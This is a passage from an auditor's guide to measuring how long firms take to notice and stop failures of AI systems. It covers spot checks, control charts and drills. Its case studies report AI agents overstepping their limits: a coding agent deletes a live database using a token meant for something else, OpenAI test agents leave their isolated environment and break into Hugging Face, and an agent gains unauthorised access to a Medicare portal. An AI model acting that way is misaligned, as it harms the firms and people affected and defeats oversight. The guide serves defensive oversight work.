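| 10:10 | The administrator switches off the order-status rule | The effects stop | 40 min |

The first three intervals make up the detection latency, 11.5 hours. The last one, 40 minutes, is the containment time. The number of wrong outputs is then

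wrong outputs = outputs per hour × share wrong × (detection latency + containment time)

At 30 replies an hour with 20% wrong, six wrong replies go out every hour. The total reaches 69 by 09:30 and 73 by 10:10. Switching off the rule doesn't help the 73 customers who already have a wrong date, so the auditor should also note when those customers would get a correction.

Splitting the delay into stages shows that, in this example, one message sat unopened for nearly 80% of the detection latency. Training reviewers better might save part of the 75 minutes before one of them saw a pattern, and a better stop button might save part of the last 40 minutes, but neither would shorten the overnight wait for someone to open the message.

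The first signal here came from a customer, which seems to be common. In a survey by Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring software and so has an interest in the result, people who build AI agents were more likely to learn of a problem from a customer complaint (52%) or from engineers' manual work (42%) than from any automated detection. Complaints are a slow way to discover a failure at night, because customers and the people who would read their complaints are asleep.

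*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of incidents involving AI agents, separates failures in a similar way. In 152 of its 695 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 42, somebody recognised the problem but could not stop the agent or take back control. A third category covers failures that people could see but had no time to stop. The 152 are probably an undercount, since a failure nobody ever noticed can't appear in a collection of incidents.

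### Four failures that need different checks

The frozen feed is only one kind of failure. The auditor should estimate the delay separately for at least four kinds, because a check that finds one in minutes may never find another.

| Failure | Why the system can still look healthy | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| It stops silently | The program is running, but nothing comes out | A heartbeat alert for missing output |
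| It produces wrong content | Replies go out quickly and without error messages | Spot checks by a person |
| It takes wrong actions | Each action completes as the system requested | Reconciliation with accounts or stock |
| Its volume runs away | Every single output looks normal | Limits on count and value |

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes operational monitoring, which checks whether a system maintains consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether it still works as intended. This distinction explains the middle column. Most status pages show only whether service is consistent. On the night of the frozen feed, the retailer's system would have answered every customer within a minute and reported no errors.

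A heartbeat alert goes off when an expected output fails to appear. It has to run outside the AI system, such as on the mail server, because a stopped system can't send an alert. Choosing how long a silence to allow is difficult. If customers write at random times and the system sends 30 replies an hour, the chance of no reply in a given ten minutes is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. A 14-hour night contains 84 such periods, so the alert would go off falsely about every other night. With twenty-minute periods, a false alarm would come about once in 17 months. If hardly anyone writes at 04:00, the alert needs a longer limit for that hour, or the firm can send a test question every 15 minutes and check that an answer comes back.

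To detect wrong actions, a company has to compare them with a record that the AI system doesn't control. If the retailer let the system refund returned goods, each refund in the payment ledger should match a parcel in the warehouse's stock records. Reading the replies would not be enough, because a polite and accurate message can accompany a refund for goods that never came back. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more broadly that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to assess what an agent is doing while it runs. Comparing records catches errors only afterwards, but the delay is easy to estimate. If the comparison runs every 24 hours, a wrong refund goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average and 24 at most, plus the time until somebody reads the result.

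A runaway is the one failure that a firm can contain before anyone notices it. If the mail server refuses to send more than 60 automatic replies an hour, customers will receive at most 60 an hour even if a fault generates thousands. Refunds also need a limit on value, since ten refunds of £5,000 would pass any sensible limit on the count. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) describes a design in which a second AI agent watches the first and hands its task to a person if the first makes the same request to another program more than, say, three times, or runs for an unusually long time.

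*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a monitoring agent has the same reliability problems as the agent it supervises, and that fixed rules offer firmer guarantees but cover few new kinds of failure. A second AI model at the retailer might check every reply against the order record and still approve the frozen date, because the record contains the same date. The auditor should therefore ask where each check gets its data, since an error in a source shared by the check and the system will pass both.

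### How long spot checks take

For wrong content, the retailer could pay somebody to read a random sample of automatic replies through the night, just after they go out. Three numbers determine how quickly this would find a fault: the share of replies checked (*s*), the share that are wrong (*w*) and the catch rate (*c*), which the seeded-error test put at 70%. If the checker reads 10% of replies, the chance that any one reply leads to a catch is

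*p* = *s* × *w* × *c* = 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.014

The chance that the fault survives *n* replies without a catch is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Adding up these chances for *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the average number of replies up to and including the first catch:

1 + (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + … = 1 ÷ *p*

This comes to about 71 replies, or 2.4 hours at 30 an hour.

The wait varies widely around the average. Half the time, the first catch comes within 50 replies, or 1.7 hours. But the chance of no catch in n replies, (1 − 0.014)ⁿ, falls below 5% only at 213 replies, so on one night in twenty the wait would be longer than about 7 hours. The auditor should report this figure along with the 2.4-hour average, so that the process owner isn't surprised by a long wait.

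A fault that affects fewer replies takes longer to find. If 2% of replies were wrong instead of 20%, the average wait would be ten times as long, or 24 hours. But the average number of wrong replies before the first catch would still be about 14, because *w* ÷ *p* simplifies to 1 ÷ (*s* × *c*). Under random spot checks, that number depends only on how much people check and how well they do it.

These estimates assume that somebody is checking at 22:00. If the same checks happen only between 08:00 and 18:00, and cover only the replies going out at the time, nobody can catch the fault in its first ten hours. The average wait rises from 2.4 to 12.4 hours, which puts the first catch at about 10:25 the next morning. On average, about 74 wrong replies would have gone out by then, 60 of them before anyone arrived. One time in twenty, the first catch comes after 15:00. If the checkers also have weekends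 off, nobody checks for 62 hours from 18:00 on Friday, long enough for 372 wrong replies to go out.

Checkers can save some of this time by starting each morning with the replies from the night before, newest first. Of the replies sent since 22:00, 20% are wrong and a checker catches 70% of those, so she has a 14% chance of catching an error in each reply she reads. On average she would find the first error after about seven replies, which takes just under half an hour at four minutes each. This change adds no work, but the 60 replies from the night have still gone out.

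### Control charts and cumulative sums

A checker can catch a wrong reply without recognising that the system has failed. The retailer's system gets 2% of its replies wrong even when it is working normally, so a checker who reads three an hour around the clock would catch one of these ordinary errors about once a day. If she raises the alarm each time, people will soon stop listening to her, but if she treats every error as ordinary, she will correct wrong dates all night and never report the frozen feed.

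Walter Shewhart, a physicist and engineer at Bell Labs, developed the control chart in the 1920s to solve this problem in factories. The chart shows how much a measurement normally varies and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside that range. For a share of errors, the usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the normal share:

limit = *p*₀ + 3 × √(*p*₀ × (1 − *p*₀) ÷ *n*)

On a normal day, the retailer's checker catches an error in 1.4% of the replies she reads (2% wrong × 70% caught). If she plots her results on a control chart in batches of *n* = 30, the upper limit is about 7.8%, so the alarm goes off at three or more errors in a batch, which would rarely happen by chance. But at three replies an hour, a batch takes ten hours to fill, so the chart would be a poor way to catch an overnight fault.

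A cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, updates a running score after every reply instead of after a batch. The score rises with each error the checker catches and falls with each reply she passes, but never goes below zero. The size of each step depends on how strongly the result suggests the fault is present. During the fault, the checker would catch an error in 14% of replies, ten times the normal rate, so an error is strong evidence of the fault. She would pass 86% of replies during the fault and 98.6% on a normal day, so a pass is only weak evidence against it. The natural logarithms of the two ratios are 2.30 and −0.137, which scale to roughly 17 points up for an error and 1 point down for a pass. If the alarm is set at 18 points, two errors trigger it when there are no more than 16 passes between them.

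Here is how the rules compare, assuming three checks an hour day and night:

| When to raise the alarm | Average wait during the fault | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| After any error | 2.4 hours | 1 day |
| When the running score reaches 18 | 5 hours | 5.6 days |
| After three errors in a batch of 30 | 12 hours, if the fault and the batch start together | 50 days |

No rule both catches the fault soonest and raises the fewest false alarms. The running score lets through about 15 more wrong replies than the first rule each time the fault occurs, but it raises about six fewer false alarms a week. That looks like a good trade-off for wrong delivery dates, but for wrong payments it might be worth having somebody look into every error. Raising the threshold above 18 would further reduce false alarms but lengthen the wait. A cumulative sum usually detects a small, lasting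 change sooner than a control chart with the same rate of false alarms, because it carries evidence over from one check to the next. A control chart is easier to explain and works well for large, sudden changes.

Both methods can also track counts that software records automatically, such as vouchers offered or replies sent per hour. These need no checker, so they arrive all night at almost no cost. Somebody still has to establish what is normal, which participants in NIST's workshops described as a gap. Rao and colleagues report that participants asked for performance baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Normal volumes also change, so a chart set up in November will probably raise false alarms in the December rush.

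### Knight Capital

An alarm shortens the delay only if somebody acts on it. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million because of a fault that ran for about 45 minutes. The software was a conventional order router with no AI in it, but the case is useful because the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) sets out what people could see at each point. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates the US securities markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying its findings.)

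In the days before 1 August, Knight installed new code on the router in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split customers' orders into smaller ones and used a counter to stop when an order was complete. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. When trading began on 1 August, new orders triggered Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because the counter no longer stopped it. The router made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

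From about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails to a group of staff, naming the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the cause. An auditor who asked only whether Knight's systems reported errors automatically would not have learned that staff generally left the reports unread.

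Soon after trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly work out where it came from because the account held several kinds of unmatched trades. The monitoring screen sent no alerts, fell behind when volume was high, and did not display the account's $2 million limit, so anyone looking at it had to know the figure already. The limit was also not connected to anything that could stop an order. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of more than $6 billion.

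Knight also contained the failure badly. It had no procedure for such an incident, and its technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old function then started on those servers too. Losses averaged about $10 million per minute of the fault, so a rule for when to disconnect the router before investigating would have saved a great deal of money.

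The checks the SEC found missing closely match two of the four in the table above. Knight did not reconcile the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and it had no firm-wide limit on value that would automatically block further orders.

Knight had reviewed its controls the year before. According to the SEC, it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. An auditor of human oversight could easily repeat the mistake by testing the retailer's alerts one by one and finding that they all work. She would do better to start with a failure, such as the frozen feed, and ask which alert would go off. She should also take the last twenty automated warnings, whatever the firm calls them, and ask who read each one and what that person did. In her estimate, she should treat a warning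 that nobody reads as if it had never been sent.

### PocketOS

Some failures are over before anyone could respond. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use to manage bookings. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It did this with an access token it had found that was meant for something else. The hosting company, Railway, carried out the request without asking for confirmation, and the latest backups were lost along with the data.

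Even if an alarm had gone off in the first second, a person would have had only eight seconds to read it, understand it and stop the agent. The formula for wrong outputs applies to harm that accumulates over time. When one action does all the harm at once, neither detection latency nor containment time makes much difference. The harm then depends mainly on whether the system is allowed to take the action and whether anyone can undo it.

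*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks might not work for AI agents, and that overseeing consequential, irreversible actions may be impossible. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, ways to undo those actions where technically feasible, and automation limits that the deployer can adjust. The Railway incident supports the more optimistic view, at least for deletions.

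Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company recovered the deleted database and that the customer has all of its data back. Earlier coverage, such as The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, had reported significant gaps in the data. The lasting harm was therefore smaller than it first appeared, though Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

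People who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it. The agent instead used a programming interface that deleted volumes immediately and permanently. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to that interface, so a deletion can now be reversed if somebody notices it in time. The delay covers any single night but not the 62 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning, so a firm without weekend staff could still lose data deleted on a Friday evening.

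For each release point in her inventory, the auditor can therefore also ask how long after release the firm can still reverse the effect. If that time is shorter than the estimated detection latency plus the containment time, only a control that works before release will help. The retailer can't recall an email, but it can correct a wrong delivery date, and the correction is useful until the customer has stayed home on the wrong day.

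### How often to check

There is no standard answer to how often a firm should monitor an AI system. Drawing on three NIST workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues list the right frequency as an open question. Participants asked what should determine it, whether checks should be scheduled or triggered by particular events, and "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The report collects expert opinion and does not test any monitoring method, so it cannot settle the question. Without a standard, a process owner who says the firm monitors "in line with industry practice" should have to explain which practice.

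An auditor can instead work backwards from the harm the firm will accept. Suppose the retailer's process owner will tolerate 20 wrong replies from one fault. At six wrong replies an hour, the fault can last 3 hours and 20 minutes. Containment takes 40 minutes, which leaves 2 hours and 40 minutes, or 80 replies in total, for detection. For a 95% chance of at least one catch within those 80 replies, *p* has to be about 0.037, so the checker must read about 26% of replies rather than 10%. That is about eight replies an hour, which takes 32 minutes of every hour of the night. This assumes that one catch is enough to raise the alarm.

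The process owner may well find this too expensive. A simple alert that goes off when a carrier's feed has not changed for 30 minutes would be cheaper and would catch this fault sooner than any human checker. However, it would find only frozen feeds. Spot checks are slower and cost more, but they can also find faults that nobody predicted.

These estimates depend on records that may be hard to put together. Rao and colleagues report that logs are often fragmented because the parts of an AI system run in different places. At the retailer, the customer's message is in the help-desk software, the reply is on the mail server, the delivery date came from the carrier and the model's own log is with the vendor. If somebody takes two hours to gather these, that time is part of the delay. NIST's participants also lacked reliable correct answers to check against, and according to one of the papers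 in the review, such answers often arrive late, cost a lot or never come. The retailer, for example, can't be certain of the true delivery date until the parcel arrives.

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. Its September 2025 report, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, calls for more use of automated systems that monitor an agent's behaviour as it happens, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or call in a person. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, how reversible they are, and its "affordances", meaning what its design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. Because no single control catches everything, the report recommends several layers of controls before, during and across an agent's steps.

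By these criteria, the retailer's order-status replies need moderate attention. The report counts sending communications as irreversible, but a wrong delivery date is usually minor and the system has few tools. Refunds would need more attention because the report also counts financial transactions as irreversible and the stakes are higher. The criteria rank processes but don't give a time in minutes, so the auditor still has to calculate it.

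The Partnership on AI's 2025 report accepts that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people or miss critical failures. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), one of whom co-wrote that report, write in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring agents at the scale companies use them. They also expect human reviewers to struggle with the alerts, as security analysts already do with thousands a day, many of them false.

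They recommend monitoring the riskiest uses most heavily and giving the others lighter checks. Anthropic did something similar with a filter for harmful outputs. A check that uses little computation screens all traffic and selects the small share that needs a more intensive one, which reduced the extra computation from 23% to about 1%. The retailer could have software compare every reply with the carrier's tracking page and send only the mismatches to a person.

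Srikumar and Nguyen also point to sampling, which the security industry adopted to keep its logs affordable. Sampling works for failures that recur but can miss those that happen only once. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can Actually Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026), a software vendor's article, describes a Google system that recorded one request in 1,024. That was enough to detect a recurring slowdown, but 99.9% of single events left no record. The frozen feed causes six errors an hour, so a sample will include one sooner or later. A deletion like the one at PocketOS happens once, so the retailer can sample its replies about parcels but should log every refund and every change to an order.

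## Testing the estimate against past incidents and drills

The estimate of 11.5 hours for the retailer's frozen feed depends on guesses about when a customer would complain and when a reviewer would see a pattern. The auditor can check it against the time the firm took to notice past failures. She can also run a drill, in which she starts a harmless fault and times the response.

### Dating past incidents

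Most firms record incidents as tickets, with a time opened and a time closed. People open a ticket once they have recognised a failure, so the time from opening to closing is roughly the containment time and excludes the detection latency. A firm that reports an average incident of 45 minutes may therefore be leaving out whole nights when failures went unnoticed.

To find out when a failure began, the auditor starts from an output that someone complained about and works back through the logs to the last correct one. The failure began between that output and the first wrong one. A change at about that time, such as a software update or an edited setting, often narrows down the date. If the firm has deleted the older logs, the auditor can only measure the delay from the oldest surviving wrong output, and should report it as a minimum.

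A failure starts with the first wrong output, which can come well after someone introduced the defect. Knight Capital installed its faulty code in the days before 1 August, but the failure began when the market opened that day. The auditor dates recognition from the first message in which someone told a colleague that the system was failing, which may be an hour older than the ticket.

She also records whether a monitor, an employee, a customer or an outsider, such as another company, noticed the failure first. The "reported by" field on a ticket is unreliable for this because it often names the employee who opened the ticket, even if that employee learned of the problem from a customer's phone call.

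The retailer has four incidents on file from the past year:

| Incident | Began, according to the logs | Recognised | Delay | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies gave an old returns address | Tuesday 16:10 | Wednesday 09:20 | 17 h 10 min | A customer |
| No replies went out | Thursday 02:05 | Thursday 02:20 | 15 min | The vendor's monitor |
| Automatic replies offered everyone a voucher | Friday 19:30 | Monday 10:00 | 62 h 30 min | An employee in finance |
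| One carrier's delivery dates stopped updating | Sunday 23:00 | Monday 11:30 | 12 h 30 min | A customer |

The last incident is close to a direct test of the estimate, and the firm took an hour longer to notice it than the auditor had predicted. The average delay is 23 hours, but one weekend accounts for two-thirds of the total. With so few incidents, it's better to list them than to rely on the average. The list also shows that the firm notices quickly when the system stops but takes longer when it sends something wrong.

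### Failures that nobody noticed

Incident records understate how long people take to notice failures, because the records omit failures that nobody noticed and are less likely to include slow discoveries than quick ones. Suppose people notice half of a firm's failures after one day and the other half after 18 months. If the auditor looks only at failures that began in the past year, she will find none of the slow ones and report an average of one day, when the true average is about nine months.

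She can partly correct for this by searching old records for a known kind of failure, whether or not anyone reported it. At the retailer, she searches a year of carrier data for periods when the delivery dates stopped changing. She finds four, only one of which has a ticket. The other three ended when the carrier restarted its feed, and nobody at the retailer ever knew about them. Those three have no detection latency to average, so she reports separately that the firm noticed one of four known failures of this kind.

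### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a large online library of AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to unexpected behaviour by the agents, and on 20 July they connected it with the attack. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

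OpenAI therefore recognised the failure nine days after the intrusion began and a week after it ended, so stopping the agents on 20 July was too late to prevent any of the intrusion.

*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gave a similar account before OpenAI published its own. It relied largely on unnamed sources, and OpenAI's spokeswoman said it contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were. OpenAI's report confirms the main dates and identifies an alert as the trigger for the investigation, whereas Reuters could not establish why staff had begun searching the logs. An auditor filling in the "who noticed" column should enter Hugging Face for the intrusion and a monitor for the activity inside OpenAI. OpenAI's staff connected the two partly by comparing their findings with what Hugging Face already knew.

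The delay is longer if measured from the first warning. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity, which responders traced to agents in a test of the same type. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After another alert on 5 July, responders took the affected service offline the same day, but tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the 23 days between 27 June and 20 July, OpenAI had alerts and people who responded to them, but nobody recognised how serious the failure was, so more alerts might not have helped.

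Containment also took longer than the first announcement might suggest. OpenAI began it on 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported that every job using the main model and its close relatives was shut down. They then found another version, which they shut down on 29 July.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to parliament. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates some events a day earlier, perhaps because of the time difference with the United States.

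OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare access by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the access turned up in a review of past agent activity, which OpenAI had begun after the July attacks. No alert or complaint had led the team to it. An auditor who examined OpenAI's known incidents in early August would not have found it.

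OpenAI notified Services Australia at 02:42 on Thursday 10 September, four weeks after documenting the access. It attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent the notice to a mailbox that the agency keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw it at 14:12 on Friday, in what the agency calls a "daily sweep". They began validating it on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday.

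The email waited 35.5 hours in a mailbox that staff supposedly checked every day. If they had checked it at the same time each day, the longest possible wait would have been 24 hours. An auditor should therefore calculate the interval between checks from the times when staff opened messages. Services Australia has a security centre that works around the clock, and its analysts were examining the report by Monday night, but its hours could not shorten the wait while the notice was in the wrong mailbox.

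Services Australia had not noticed the problem on its own and confirmed it 88 days after the access. The government's investigation will examine why its systems failed to detect the agent, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

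### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

An older failure in ordinary administration lasted much longer. From October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to decide whether benefit claimants had committed fraud. MiDAS followed fixed rules, and the judge in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". One rule treated anyone who did not answer a questionnaire in time as having committed fraud. The program usually made these decisions at night.

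The system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and a state review of some of them found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency stopped the automatic decisions in August 2015, about 22 months after they began.

People outside the agency had objected earlier. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2015) reported in April 2015 that the Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy group, was suing over fraud findings made without human oversight. Benefit claimants and a trade union were also plaintiffs in the case, *Zynda v. Arwood*. The same month, the backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000, according to a state audit reported by FOX 17 (2016). The backlog was a strong but ambiguous signal, because it had started to grow before MiDAS launched.

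The case shows how easily an auditor can get a failure's starting date wrong. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a later appeal ruling, dates the emergence of "problems" to August 2015, when the agency switched off the automatic decisions. An auditor who took that date as the onset would calculate a delay of zero. But Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports a review of cases going back to October 2013.

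The system's logs were better evidence than people's accounts. A witness for the agency examined one woman's file and concluded that an employee had made the fraud decisions. But the word "batch", which marked automatic steps, appeared beside each change of status, and the changes happened within seconds of each other, between 20:00 and 01:00.

Staff handled some of the cases, but their involvement gave little protection. By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Employees who applied the agency's method correctly would have had no reason to report an error, which may be why the challenge came from outside.

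Switching off the decisions did not stop all their effects. The agency kept taking money from the wages and tax refunds of the woman with the "batch" file until July 2016. She later admitted the alleged fraud in a settlement with the agency. In January 2024, a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 other people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

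### How far these cases apply to other firms

| Organisation | Failure began | Organisation recognised it | Who noticed first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 9 days |
| OpenAI (Medicare) | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | OpenAI, in a look-back review | Up to 54 days |
| Services Australia | 19 June 2026 | 15 September 2026 | OpenAI | 88 days |
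| Michigan's agency | October 2013 | By August 2015 | Claimants and their lawyers | Up to 22 months |

These delays are not reliable forecasts for the retailer. Cases become public when they go badly, so public cases include few failures that somebody stopped in ten minutes. The OpenAI cases are also unusual. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was testing highly capable agents with safeguards switched off, and it argues that the monitoring on its commercial products would have caught the behaviour. The retailer's system writes about parcels and has no comparable abilities.

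Discovering a failure is easier for an ordinary firm than for OpenAI in some ways and harder in others. The retailer's mistakes reach customers, who complain, whereas few people outside OpenAI could have seen its tests. Reuters' sources also said OpenAI ran so many tests at once that employees struggled to keep up with the data. But OpenAI has on-call security staff and specialised monitoring, which many retailers lack.

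The human part of the delay carries over best to other organisations. A notice can sit in a mailbox anywhere, and anyone on call can decide that an alert is not serious enough to stop the work. The Michigan case is the closest match for a business, since it involved ordinary software making routine decisions at night. But a shopper with a wrong delivery date finds out when the parcel doesn't come, while some of the people accused in Michigan did not learn of the decision until after the deadline for appeal.

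### Tabletop, test copy or live process

A drill can take place around a table, in a separate copy of the system or in the live process.

| Form | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop discussion | Whether staff know the procedure and agree on who does what | Unread mailboxes, missing permissions and people who are asleep |
| Test copy | Whether the alert goes off and the stop control works | Whether a real alert reaches a person, since the copy may have other recipients and permissions |
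| Live process | How long each stage takes at the real hour | Complaints from real customers, if the fault affects only invented ones |

It makes sense to start with a tabletop discussion, which takes little effort and poses no risk to customers. If it reveals that nobody in the room knows how to switch off the order-status rule, a night-time drill would be pointless. But a discussion held at 14:00 can't measure how long people take to notice a failure at 22:00. When the retailer's staff talk through the frozen feed, they all agree that the alert "goes to IT", and nobody asks who in IT reads it at night. The test copy comes next, mainly to check that the fault and the means of ending it both work. Only a drill on the live process can measure how long the alert goes unread.

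### Designing a failure drill

After seeing the auditor's estimate, the retailer's process owner has installed an alert that goes off when a carrier's delivery dates have not changed for 30 minutes. The auditor wants to know whether it shortens the delay. She plans the drill like this:

1. **Choose a harmless fault.** She uses an invented carrier, with invented customers like those in the seeded-error test. The fault freezes that carrier's delivery dates and no others.
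2. **Limit its reach.** The mail server again holds every message to these customers, and a timer restores the dates at noon the next day even if everyone forgets. She tries out both beforehand.
3. **Agree who may abort.** One named manager stays up to watch the real process and has the means to end the drill at once. She must do so if a test reply reaches a real customer, if a real incident begins, or if a responder is about to do something costly, such as shutting down the firm's email. Otherwise she doesn't intervene.
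4. **Tell few people.** Staff know that drills take place but not when. The administrator's deputy prepares the fault, so that the auditor can time the administrator like everybody else.
5. **Start outside office hours.** A fault at 11:00 would test the firm at its best.
6. **Define each stage in advance.** The logs give the times of the fault, the alert and the stop. Recognition is the moment when someone first tells another person that the system is failing, or begins to stop it.
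7. **Require a real stop.** "I would switch off the rule" doesn't count. Switching it off means that some real questions about parcels have to wait for a reviewer, which the process owner accepts beforehand.

Because no real customer can complain, the auditor also writes one complaint herself and sends it from an invented customer's account at 23:00.

### The retailer's drill

The deputy freezes the dates on a Tuesday evening:

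| Time | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:50 | The invented carrier's dates freeze | – |
| 22:20 | The alert goes off and sends an email | 30 min |
| 08:40 | A technician opens the mailbox and sees the alert | 10 h 20 min |
| 08:55 | The technician tells the process owner that the feed has failed | 15 min |
| 09:45 | The administrator switches off the order-status rule | 50 min |

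The detection latency is 11 hours 5 minutes and the containment time is 50 minutes. At six wrong replies an hour, a real fault lasting that long would have produced about 72, compared with 73 in the original estimate. The alert worked as designed, but it would have reduced the number of customers given a wrong date by only about one.

The administrator had sent the alert to a shared IT mailbox that nobody reads at night, and the wait there accounts for 93% of the detection latency. The second signal, the auditor's complaint, reached a person 20 minutes before the alert did. A reviewer opened it at 08:20 and corrected the date, but took no further action before going on to the next message.

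### Authority to stop the system

The drill did not show whether anyone could have stopped the system at 22:20, because the alert never reached the on-call technician. By the time someone saw it, the administrator was at work. When a drill stalls at one stage, it tests the later stages only under the conditions that apply when it resumes. The auditor therefore tests the night-time stop separately by phoning the on-call technician at 22:30 one evening, telling her that this is a drill and reading out the alert.

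The technician understands the problem by 22:35, but her login doesn't let her change the order-status rule. Her instructions also require the consent of the process owner, who doesn't answer the phone. She could shut down all outgoing email, but she is reluctant to do so. The auditor ends the exercise at 23:45, so the containment time at night is known only to be more than 70 minutes.

Ghanem regards last-resort authority to halt a system as one of three functions that should remain with people, because all of the system's internal checks may be compromised. The auditor should check that whoever is on call will be awake, can make the decision alone, has the login and permissions to carry it out, and knows what else will stop. She should also ask what happened to the last person who stopped something unnecessarily.

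Staff also need a rule about when to stop. OpenAI's on-call responders investigated the alert on 27 June and still advised against stopping the test. A rule is easiest to write when a mistaken stop does little harm. If the retailer's technician switches off the order-status rule unnecessarily, about 30 customers an hour wait until morning for an answer. If she wrongly leaves it on during a frozen feed, six customers an hour get a wrong date. The process owner can decide during the day which is worse, so the technician doesn't have to decide at 22:35.

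### Repeating the drill at weekends and holidays

One failed drill disproves the claim that somebody sees every alert promptly. A successful drill supports the claim only weakly, because it tests one kind of fault on one night with one person on call, and knowing that drills take place may have made that person more alert than usual.

Even the failed drill understates the retailer's delay, because it took place on a Tuesday. If the technician opens the shared mailbox only once each working day, at 08:40, an alert sent at 22:20 on a Friday would go unread for 58 hours and 20 minutes. If the later stages took as long as in the drill, the fault would produce about 360 wrong replies. Over Easter, from Thursday evening to Tuesday morning, it would produce nearly 650.

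The average is also worse than a weekday drill suggests. Four of the week's five gaps between mailbox checks last 24 hours, and the one from Friday to Monday lasts 72. An alert at a random moment has a 72 in 168 chance of falling in the long gap, where the average wait is 36 hours. In the other gaps, the average wait is 12 hours. Overall, this gives

(72 ÷ 168) × 36 + (96 ÷ 168) × 12 ≈ 22.3 hours

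which is more than twice the wait in Tuesday's drill.

Real failures also happen on weekends. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a Saturday or Sunday, and the intrusion at Hugging Face began on a Saturday. Three alerts don't establish a pattern, but they are a good reason to run some tests on weekends.

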